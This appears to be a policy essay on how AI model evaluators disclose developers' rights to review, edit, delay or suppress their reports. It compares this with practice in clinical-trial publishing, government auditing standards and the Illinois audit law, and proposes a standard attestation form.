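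American law exempts from mandatory public disclosure the confidential commercial information that a company has given to an agency. A 1987 executive order generally requires the agency to notify the company and let it object before releasing such information. If someone asks an agency for a developer's comments on a draft report, the developer could therefore also get to comment on whether the public should see them.

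Freedom of information requests about security agencies are likely to fail, because British law gives an absolute exemption to information that the intelligence agency GCHQ supplied or that relates to it. AISI built its recent simulated networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. If the centre had asked AISI to remove a paragraph about Zero Energy, a reader could not use the law to find out. The centre might have a good reason, such as that the paragraph described a technique that would work against real networks, but outsiders would have to take that on trust.

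### Whether a public body is more independent

Funding is the first argument for government institutes, but their connection to the state may protect them more. A developer that stopped working with METR after a harsh report would attract some criticism, but one that stopped working with the British government would offend people who write laws and buy software. Developers also have reason to trust an institute that can handle classified material, and may show it information they would withhold from a nonprofit. Legislators can summon officials and ask what they removed from reports.

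However, AISI says it can switch off developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", and a developer could withdraw that trust. The British government also wants investment from some of the companies that AISI tests, and a minister about to announce a data centre would not welcome a damning report on the company paying for it.

The two powers can also combine. A developer with no right to change an institute's report might persuade a minister to delay it until after a launch, which would not be possible with a nonprofit because it has no minister in charge of it. The institute could then truthfully state that the developer had no power over the text, and officials might not even know why the minister wanted the delay.

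Readers can't correct for a government's influence as easily as for a developer's. A developer will usually want a milder report on its own model's dangers, so readers can be more suspicious of reassuring passages than of alarming ones. But a government may want mild findings about a domestic company and harsh ones about a foreign rival, and a department defending its institute's budget may prefer alarming results. On present evidence, the institutes are less exposed than most nonprofits to financial pressure, and perhaps somewhat less exposed to threats over access, but whether that makes a particular report more independent depends on what the government wanted from it.

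Britain's rules for official statistics generally let ministers and officials see figures no more than 24 hours before publication, and departments publish lists of who had that access. AISI could publish a similar list with each test report without revealing anything about the model. The list would show whether a minister's office had seen the draft, but not whether the developer had spoken to the minister.

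## What standards and laws require evaluators to disclose

METR told readers about OpenAI's review rights, while the government institutes have mostly left such information out. Both were free to choose, because an evaluator has to disclose a developer's rights only if a law or a standard it has adopted requires it. Existing standards and laws deal mostly with money and redactions, and much less with a developer's power to stop a report.

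### What evaluation reports disclosed up to early 2025

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed an "audit card", a structured account of who carried out an evaluation, what they tested and on what terms. They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, against this template. For each feature, a report got two points for a comprehensive account, one for a minimal account and none for leaving it out. The scores measured disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it.

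The "integrity" feature covers how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest, their pay and their contracts, including NDAs. It had the lowest average score of any feature, at 0.15 out of 2. Three of the 20 reports scored one point each, and the rest scored zero. Those three were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google, and the contracts they described were mostly those of the people who had provided a human baseline for comparison with the model. The seven reports by METR, Apollo and the government institutes all scored zero.

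Evaluators may have had reasons other than concealment for omitting such details. An evaluation developer at an AI company told Staufer and colleagues that reports leave them out because their writers lack time or believe the technical details show quality well enough. The study also predates METR's first note on OpenAI's review, from August 2025, so practice has since improved, at least at METR.

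The reports did much better on "review", averaging 1.10, but readers can learn little about developers' rights from this score. Staufer et al. use "review" to mean independent review of the methods, for example by colleagues who took no part in the evaluation. In an appendix, they sort the 24 details they first considered into features. They put peer review under "review", but they put "How did they work with the model developers" under "integrity", on which nearly every report scored zero.

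Their full checklist covers more of a developer's rights, with questions about who reviewed the report, what relationship the reviewers had to the developer, what changed as a result, which NDAs bound the evaluators and what the public version leaves out. An evaluator that answered all of these fully would disclose most review rights. But the checklist has no question about whether the developer could have refused publication. If a developer held a veto but never used it, the evaluator could truthfully answer that the review had changed nothing, and readers might not learn of the veto. The checklist is also only a "flexible guide" that nobody has to complete.

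Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosure of integrity, and three of those were the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Of the six jurisdictions whose rules they studied, they credited only the European Union with requiring or recommending this disclosure. That seems generous, because their appendix notes that the draft EU code they examined required checks for conflicts of interest but did not explicitly require anyone to report the results.

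### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's version

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, have written a standard for their own work called AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The current version dates from 4 December 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard says an evaluator needs sufficient access to the model, with open-ended queries as the minimum, and enough computing power and time to explore. The evaluator also needs "analytic autonomy" over the scope and methods of the evaluation and the presentation of the results.

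Autonomy over presentation is the condition most relevant to review rights. A developer's right to comment clearly satisfies it, because the evaluator can refuse the changes. It is less clear whether Anthropic's right to edit METR's summaries satisfies the condition, although METR's sign-off on the final wording might count as autonomy.

SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, and its published principles show how one evaluator applies the standard. SecureBio controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up of its public reports. Developers see each report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings." When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

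SecureBio also has a procedure for deciding what is too dangerous to publish. It checks whether the material appears in a reference set called BioTIER, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments. A developer would therefore have trouble getting an embarrassing passage removed just by claiming that it endangered public safety. The developer could still claim that the passage was intellectual property, which the principles also protect, without specifying who would settle a dispute.

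An evaluator can control a report's wording and still need the developer's permission to publish it. The "Supplier" excerpts from OpenAI's contracts require written approval for publications, and SecureBio's principles neither rule out such a term nor commit it to disclosing one. SecureBio has published its own reports on pre-release models, including GPT-5.5. But it promises a report or statement only "where public disclosure is appropriate", so if none appears, readers can't tell whether SecureBio decided against publishing or the developer prevented it.

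When SecureBio does publish its findings, it publishes them alongside the developer's report so that nobody takes them out of context. This is a good remedy for a selective system card, since readers can compare the two. But the developer isn't responsible for every missing detail, because SecureBio itself keeps some test questions private and reports overall scores, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise their models for them. It discloses which evaluations are private.

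Adan and colleagues object that standards such as AEF-1 have mostly been developed by organisations that already have the resources to meet them. A well-known American evaluator may be able to refuse a developer's terms, while a smaller one elsewhere has to accept them or go without access to the model. A standard that forbade approval rights might exclude the smaller evaluator without making anyone more independent. A duty to *disclose* the approval right would be easier to meet, as long as the contract allowed the evaluator to reveal its terms.

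That secrecy also makes evaluators' independence harder to study. When Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes, they couldn't see the confidential contract terms, so they had to judge independence by outward signs. They found that parties other than the developer can also control an evaluator's work. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and its staff were credited as co-authors. But the tests ran on the lead institute's platform, and Kenya had no documented right to rerun them or reuse the tools. Adan and colleagues want participants to be free to publish separately. A disclosure that covered only developers' rights would leave out the control a lead institute can have over its partners.

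### Guidance from institutes and the industry

Evaluators who work inside a company need more detailed agreements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these cover access, information handling, the evaluator's independence, conflicts of interest and legal protection. Its proposals include narrow redaction rights, editorial control for the evaluator, a time limit on the developer's check for errors and a statement of whether redactions matter. OpenAI's published excerpts set no deadline for a reply, so a slow reply could delay a report until after a launch.

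The Canadian guidance from ISED makes maximum transparency the default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. According to AISI's summary, evaluators may withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on biological hazards or details of jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and to keep test questions from contaminating later results. The summary does not list commercial secrecy, which Anthropic has often cited for its redactions, as a reason to withhold material.

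ISED wants evaluators to signal conflicts of interest, which could arguably include a developer's veto, since a veto gives the evaluator a reason to please the developer. But many evaluators would take "conflict of interest" to mean money, shares and jobs, and would leave the veto out in good faith. The Canadian institute would do better to name approval rights explicitly if it wants readers to know about them.

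The network that ran the joint tests has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Kenya. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in July 2026 it issued guidance for third-party evaluators. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes such evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance concerns automated tests, in which software, often another language model, scores each answer. Advice on scoring can make a result more accurate, but readers also need to know whether the evaluator was free to publish it.

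The Frontier Model Forum describes how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", but this description doesn't bind evaluators. The Forum lists "methodological independence" among the benefits of such assessments, which covers the choice of tests but not the freedom to publish the scores.

### The Illinois audit law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as unique among the state laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, so as of December 2026 no developer has had to publish an audit.

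The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to test a model the way METR or SecureBio would.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the result. The auditor's report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results, so the signed report is much like an attestation after the developer has redacted it.

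The Act doesn't require the report to state the fee, or whether the developer could read, comment on or approve a draft. The section on audits neither grants nor forbids these rights, so a developer could perhaps write them into the auditor's contract. The Illinois General Assembly does require auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may limit what the contract can allow.

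The developer, not the auditor, publishes the report. It has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Suppose the auditor writes, "The developer skipped its own biological-weapons test before two of five releases." If the developer removes "two of five", it must describe the "character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits.

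Readers would then see that something was missing and what reason the developer gave. The Illinois Act does not list embarrassment as a permitted reason. In this respect it is stricter than Anthropic's agreement with METR, which covered any non-public information. But the Act does not give the auditor a right, as METR had, to tell readers whether the findings depend on the missing material, and it lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements that could prevent the auditor from commenting.

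State officials may not be able to check the redactions either. The developer sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions. The audit clause doesn't entitle them to an unredacted copy, although the Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected them to receive some, since it exempted any they hold from freedom of information requests. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a reader who suspected an improper redaction could complain but could not sue under it.

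A developer can also limit what an auditor is able to write. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but it let developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that excessive control over an evaluator's notes and records can undermine the evaluator's independence. An auditor who can't take away or copy the evidence for a finding will find it harder to defend that finding if the developer disputes it.

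The Act makes a silent exit harder because a developer without an audit breaks the law. Levi and colleagues report civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any repeat. The same penalties apply if a developer fails to publish a required document. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer might prefer to pay that than publish a very damaging audit, though people would notice the missing report and the attorney general would probably ask why.

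Changing auditors would attract less attention. The 30-day deadline starts when the developer receives the report, so a developer that expected bad news could end the contract before the auditor delivered the report and hire someone else. Staufer and colleagues say an audit card should address such "opinion shopping". The Illinois list of required contents does not clearly oblige the second auditor to mention the first.

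The Act has less effect on outside tests of models. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card, and summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." The sentence "METR tested the model before release" might satisfy this requirement, even if the developer had the right to edit METR's findings. But if developers name their evaluators, readers will notice when an evaluator's own report never appears. Illinois also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. A system card that badly distorted an evaluator's warning might break that rule.

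### California, New York, the European Union and the White House Accord

Illinois based much of its law on California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, to which Illinois added the mandatory audit. Advocates had also pushed for third-party oversight in the two earlier laws, but MultiState reports that neither final law included it. In California and New York, evaluators and developers can still settle most publication terms privately.

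The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary but recognised way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Staufer and colleagues criticised its third draft, from March 2025, under which developers would send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" that covered evaluators' expertise, methods and resources but did not have to include conflicts of interest. Their criticism may not apply to the final Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

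The draft would have given the AI Office access to unredacted frameworks and evaluation results, whereas the Illinois audit clause gives officials only a redacted report. A regulator with the full text can check whether a redaction hides something important, even if the public can't. But this helps readers only if the regulator tells them its conclusion. Readers of an evaluator's public report would still need to know whether the developer had approved it.

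The White House Accord could produce outside audits sooner than the Illinois law. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist. The commitments are voluntary, and hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee a public report. If the auditors publish, their contracts will determine how much control the companies have over the text.

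### Required disclosures compared

The table lists what each text would require a published report, or the developer's accompanying document, to disclose. The first two texts are voluntary, and the Illinois law is not yet in force.

| Text | Approval right | Redactions | Payment | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues' checklist | Indirectly, through questions about NDAs and reviewers | Yes | Yes | No |
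| SecureBio's principles | No | Yes, including whether they affect the conclusions | Yes, including when there was none | No |
| Illinois audit report | No | Yes, but the developer describes them | Conflicts of interest, but not the fee | No, though having no audit breaks the law |
| Illinois transparency report | No | Yes, but the developer describes them | No | No, though it must summarise evaluators' involvement |

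## Evidence from medicine and public auditing on disclosing a sponsor's rights

The rules for AI evaluators are too new for anyone to have checked whether evaluators' disclosures match their contracts, but researchers have made that check in medicine. Drug companies pay for many clinical trials, often run by doctors at universities and hospitals, under agreements that commonly let the company read, delay or forbid the resulting paper. Before a trial starts, the investigators send a research ethics committee a *protocol*, a detailed plan that often includes the terms for publication. Anyone who obtains the protocol can compare those terms with what the authors later told readers.

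### What the trial protocols showed

Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues published such a comparison in *JAMA* in 2006. They read 88 Danish protocols for company-initiated trials, 44 from 1994 and 1995 and 44 from 2004. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) reports that the protocols' terms constrained the investigators' right to publish in 40 of the older trials and 41 of the newer ones. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) adds that companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials, and that none of the papers from the older group mentioned the constraints.

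Kasenda and colleagues then made a larger comparison of their own. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada gave them full access to protocols from 2000 to 2003. They didn't ask the investigators or companies for permission, because those with poor reporting practices might have refused. Of the 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of these, the company had the right to reject the paper or at least to review it. Another 39 left the investigators free to publish, and 24 referred to a separate document that the researchers couldn't see.

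Of the 432 trials with readable terms, 268 had led to a journal paper. The company held a right over the text in 240 of those. Of these 240 papers, 177 did not mention any agreement, 45 disclosed the company's right, and 18 included wording that suggested the authors had been free to publish.

These counts show how much a reader could have learned from each kind of statement:

| What the authors told readers | Papers | Papers where the company held a right | Share |
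|---|---|---|---|
| The company had a right over the text | 46 | 45 | 98% |
| Nothing about an agreement | 197 | 177 | 90% |
| No constraints on publication | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| All papers | 268 | 240 | 90% |

A company held a right in 90% of the trials whose authors mentioned no agreement, the same rate as across all the papers, so silence was uninformative. Apparent statements of independence weren't much more informative, since 18 of 25 were wrong. Only admissions of constraint were reliable, probably because authors have no reason to invent them.

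Some of the 18 statements may have been honest. Kasenda and colleagues counted even a right to review a paper as a constraint, and an investigator who was free to ignore the company's comments might well have described herself as unconstrained. The researchers had meant to separate a right to reject a paper from a right to review it, but they merged the two because the protocols were often too ambiguous to show whether a company had a veto.

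They also did not ask the investigators whether companies had used their rights, so they couldn't estimate how many papers changed, came out late or never appeared as a result. They found no paper for 153 of the 393 trials in which a company had such rights (39%), compared with 11 of the 39 in which none did (28%). This difference could be due to chance. Academics had also sponsored most of the trials without such rights, and those trials may have differed in other ways too.

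Companies could also influence the text through employees who helped to write the paper, since a co-author doesn't need a contractual right to propose milder wording. At least one author was an employee of the company in 260 of the 388 papers that Kasenda and colleagues found, including 14 of the 37 whose authors suggested that they had unrestricted rights.

Paludan-Müller and colleagues distinguished the rights more clearly in a newer Danish sample. They used freedom of information requests to get documents for 42 trials that ethics committees had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. The company could review publications in 30 of the trials. In 14 trials the investigators could ignore its comments, but in 13 they had to comply, which comes close to an approval right. The company could delay publication in 21 trials. In 23 it could stop the trial early for any reason, much as an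 AI developer with a withdrawal right can leave an evaluation.

None of the consent documents for the 30 constrained trials told patients about the constraints. Many people join trials to help others and would probably want to know that a company could delay the results. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to get the documents, so they couldn't publish detailed examples of the terms.

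Medicine's record on disclosure was therefore poor. The early AI reports that Staufer and colleagues scored were probably no better, as they hardly ever described the evaluators' contracts.

### What medical journals ask authors to declare

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets rules that its member journals apply and many others adopt voluntarily. Under ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), authors should name their sponsors and explain what part each played in

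- the design of the study
- the collection, analysis and interpretation of the data
- the writing of the report
- any restrictions on submitting the report for publication.

If the sponsor had no such role and imposed no restrictions, the authors should say so. Readers can then tell that an author who leaves the statement out has broken a rule. Authors should also explain what access they had to the data.

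Beyond disclosure, the committee tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their ability to analyse the data, or to write and publish "independently when and where they choose". An editor may ask to see the agreement in confidence, and the committee treats it as misconduct if authors deliberately fail to report a relationship that its disclosure form covers. In January 2026, the committee revised its guidance on sponsors' agreements and added a section on access to data (ICMJE, 2026). Research agreements should now expressly give authors access to the data behind the results, and when academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data.

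In 2001 the editors accepted that a sponsor should be able to read a manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, before publication. Kasenda and colleagues likewise accept a limited delay for a pending patent, but don't think a general reference to confidentiality justifies one. The "Supplier" excerpts from OpenAI's contracts have no time limit and would meet neither standard.

ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* defines sources of support to include equipment and drugs as well as grants. By that definition, the free tokens METR receives from developers would count as support whenever METR used them for the work in question.

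A journal editor can enforce these rules by refusing a paper. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites, where no editor can ask to see the contract before publication. The committee also has no authority to monitor or enforce the rules at journals outside its membership.

### Comment without a veto in public auditing

Public auditors have a procedure that lets the audited body dispute a report without controlling it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, writes the "Yellow Book", the standards that it and many other public auditors follow. The latest edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), mainly changed how audit organisations manage quality and kept the existing procedure for comments.

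Under that procedure, auditors must obtain the views of responsible officials on the findings, conclusions and recommendations. The auditors print a written reply in full or in summary. If the officials reply only orally, the auditors write a summary and let the officials check it. The auditors must then assess any objection. They change the report if the objection is valid and supported by evidence, and if they disagree, they explain why in the report. If an agency doesn't comment within a reasonable time, the auditors publish anyway and state that it did not comment. GAO generally gives agencies between 7 and 30 days to comment.

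GAO's 2016 report on the FBI's face recognition system shows how this works. The system compared a photograph with a database and returned up to 50 possible matches. In the FBI's tests, a list of 50 included the right person 86% of the time when that person was in the database. GAO criticised the FBI for not testing shorter lists, which users could also request, and for not assessing how often the system made errors. GAO drafted six recommendations, including further tests, and sent the draft to the Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department.

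The department agreed with one recommendation, partly agreed with two and rejected three. It argued that the existing test was enough because the system only gave investigators leads. GAO answered that a test on lists of 50 did not show how well the system worked on shorter ones. After considering the department's comments, GAO clarified one recommendation and updated another, but kept all six. It reported the disagreement on the summary page at the front of the report.

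If the department had held an approval right, it could have withheld consent until GAO dropped the criticism of the tests. If GAO had only sent a courtesy draft, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report, readers might have learned that the department saw the text but not what it objected to. Printing the objections also helps the audited body, which can put its case to the same readers without having to persuade the auditor.

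Under the standards, auditors who leave sensitive information out of a report must tell readers that they have done so and what circumstances made it necessary. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and reword the report if readers might otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. They can put the omitted material in a separate report for people authorized to read it.

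METR's redaction statements address whether the *evaluator's* conclusions depend on what is missing. The Yellow Book rule also covers what readers will conclude from the remaining text. In the invented report on network attacks, a misuse filter had stopped 31 of 40 attempts. An auditor following this rule could not have deleted the sentence about the filter and left "40 attempts" unchanged.

GAO has applied the rule to material as hazardous as what an AI evaluation might contain. In a 2018 report on the cybersecurity of American weapons, it told readers that it was withholding details of the vulnerabilities and not identifying the programme offices it had interviewed or the security assessments it had reviewed, so that it could publish an unclassified version. It also planned to give Congress a classified briefing.

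### Whether readers make use of a disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. But a reader who learns that a developer could veto a report still has to decide how much less to believe it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how well people make this kind of correction and found that disclosure can make things worse.

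Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The researchers recruited 147 students and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each jar held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value for each jar, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.

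The researchers paid one group of advisers more when the estimator was accurate, and the other two groups more when the estimator guessed high. In one of these two groups, the estimator saw a note about this incentive in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. The average jar held $18.16.

| How the adviser was paid | Average suggestion | Average excess over the adviser's own best estimate |
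|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| For a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the scepticism they expect from their audience, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

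The average suggestion rose by $4, so estimators who knew about the conflict needed to mark it down by about $4 more than those who didn't to reach the same guess. They didn't mark it down enough, and their guesses were higher than the other group's, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

More explicit warnings may not solve this. Cain describes another experiment, with Moore, in which 112 students were asked for figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from somebody trying to make them answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or got a vague notice like those in financial documents. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

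Later work supports part of the 2005 result. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published further experiments in 2011, and Sunita Sah repeated one of them in 2019. FORRT's replication database lists her attempt as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. But Sah, like Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in 2011, found little or no evidence that disclosure led recipients of advice to guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. The 2005 finding that disclosure left recipients worse off may therefore not generalize. The lack of evidence for more discounting is less reassuring, because disclosure is supposed to protect recipients by leading them to discount the advice.

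Disclosure seems to work better when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict. In the coin experiment, the researchers assigned the conflict, so advisers could only choose how to behave under it. Medical Xpress (2014) reports on three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein. In the first, 97 pairs of advisers and advisees estimated the number of filled dots on a grid. In the later experiments, when advisers could turn down the conflicting incentive, a disclosure requirement made them more likely to do so, because they could then declare that they had no conflict. This benefit doesn't depend on readers knowing how to correct for bias.

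Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that made drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both generic and branded, so it did more than correct a bias towards expensive brands. A federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Another study found that payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Doctors with small conflicts of interest may have decided that the payments weren't worth the embarrassment.

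The advisers in these experiments earned more if a stranger made a mistake, and they had no reputation to protect. An evaluator subject to a developer's veto earns nothing extra when readers are falsely reassured, and other experts will read its work for years, so it has little reason to exaggerate a model's safety just because it has disclosed the veto. It is easier to imagine disclosure acting as a moral licence. An evaluator that has warned readers not to treat its report as oversight might feel less obliged to resist small changes to its wording, though nothing suggests that METR's warnings have had this effect.

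If the experiments are a guide, disclosing review rights will change contracts more than it changes how readers interpret a report. Evaluators would have a reason to negotiate away a veto they would otherwise have to disclose, and could advertise truthfully that "the developer had no right to approve this text". Transluce and METR both publicised in late 2026 that they were not subject to a veto, which fits this explanation, although AI companies were also under political pressure to give evaluators access on better terms.

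### How far the comparison with AI evaluation holds

A drug company and an AI developer have similar reasons to want control over a report. Each sells the product under test, has real secrets to protect and knows more about the product than the people testing it. In both fields, the contract sets the company's rights, and the reader usually sees only the publication. If an AI report doesn't mention such rights, the protocol studies give good reason not to take the omission as evidence of independence, especially since some of OpenAI's contracts make their own terms confidential.

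The comparison with medicine is weaker on bargaining power, because AI evaluators have less of it than universities do. A drug company usually can't sell a new drug without trials, so it needs someone to run them, though it can hire a contractor instead of a university. Universities can also refuse bad terms together. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey of 107 American medical schools, about 85% of which would not approve contracts that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. An AI developer can generally release a model without any outside test. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that turns one down loses a large part of its field. GAO doesn't have this problem, because federal law gives it a right to agencies' records.

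Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a handful of published model agreements would cover most of the industry, whereas nobody could read every drug company's contracts. Journalists could also follow each developer's record with each evaluator. But there are too few evaluations for a statistical study like that of Kasenda and colleagues, and one suppressed report could matter more than any percentage such a study might produce.

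AI evaluators can adopt only some of medicine's rules because their findings can be hazardous. The results of a drug trial seldom help anyone cause a catastrophe, so the medical editors can ask that authors be free to publish whenever and wherever they choose. An evaluator with an unpublished method for defeating a model's safeguards shouldn't have that freedom. The auditors' rules suit this case better because they are written for situations where some information has to stay secret, and they focus on what readers should be told about what was withheld.

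AI reports also go out of date faster. A 60-day delay matters little for a paper on a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 15 days after first getting access to the model, and a developer may replace a model within months. A review period that medical editors consider moderate could delay a warning until it was no longer useful.

The greatest difference between medicine and AI evaluation is that medicine keeps records of studies that were never published. Kasenda and colleagues could identify 153 trials in which a company had rights over publication and no paper appeared, because ethics committees had kept the protocols. Journals on the medical editors' committee now also require investigators to register a trial publicly before the first patient joins, so that others can notice if the results never appear. No ethics committee holds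 the contracts for AI evaluations, and no public register lists the evaluations that have started. A researcher repeating the study on AI would have to begin with the published reports, and would miss every evaluation that a developer had kept unpublished.

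## What an attestation should say about who could change it

Evaluators have no standard form for telling readers about a developer's rights, and existing lists of what to disclose tend to omit those rights. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a public statement with required sections on the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. An evaluator could complete either list without revealing that the developer had approved the statement's wording.

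The form below is a proposal to fill this gap. It combines existing practices, mainly METR's notes on independence, the medical editors' questions about sponsors, and the public auditors' rules on omissions. No evaluator yet uses the whole form. Attestations need it most because their readers see little else, but an evaluator could also attach it to a full report.

| Item | Question it answers | Failure it prevents |
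|---|---|---|
| Developer's rights | What could the developer do to each text, and until when? | Readers mistake silence for independence |
| Other people's influence | Who else could change or delay the text? | A minister or funder changes the text, and the evaluator truthfully reports that the developer didn't |
| Changes | What changed after the review, on what ground, and did it affect the conclusions? | An embarrassing finding disappears as "confidential" |
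| Refused requests | What did the evaluator ask for and not get? Which of the developer's requests did it refuse? | An evaluator that couldn't look reports that it found nothing |
| Withdrawal | Could the developer have left without readers finding out? | Readers assume that every evaluation led to a report |
| Payment, credits and access | What did the evaluator receive, and what could the developer stop providing? | "Unpaid" conceals a large gift, or the need for another invitation |
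| Approval of the statement | Could the developer change any of these answers? | Readers trust a disclosure that the developer edited |

The evaluator should answer every item, even if the answer is "none". Adan and colleagues studied evaluation projects through public documents, so they had to read "not documented" as unreported rather than absent. A blank item in an attestation would leave readers with the same uncertainty.

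### What a useful answer contains

The developer's rights can differ from one document to another, so the evaluator should list them separately. It might write, "The developer can forbid publication of our full report until 1 March 2027. It wrote the summary in its system card, and we could comment on that summary but not change it." With the date, readers know when to look for the full report. For summaries that a company writes itself, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the auditor attest that the summary is fair. This would help readers as long as the auditor could refuse to attest and could tell them that it had refused.

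A contract won't reveal everyone who can influence a text. CAISI, the US institute, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. No agreement with a developer would mention an arrangement like that. The evaluator should therefore name every outside office that saw the draft or could delay it, whether or not it had a formal right to.

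For each change that followed the developer's review, readers need to know roughly where it was, the reason for it and its effect. The evaluator should describe the effect on both its own conclusions and readers' ability to check them. Trivial corrections can share a line, such as "six corrections to dates and spelling". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record with the auditor's answers.

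Refused requests for access can matter more than edits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the team that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. A reader who didn't know this would overestimate what the team could have found. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record each request for more information, including when and why they made it and its implications for the assessment. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding information.

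The attestation should also list the developer's unsuccessful requests for changes. If a developer asked ten times for milder wording and the evaluator refused every time, the report would still be as the evaluator wanted it. But readers would learn something about how the developer behaves, and could be more careful with reports on the same developer by evaluators who find it harder to refuse.

An attestation needs only one sentence about withdrawal, such as "The developer could have withdrawn at any time before 1 May, and we could not have told anyone."

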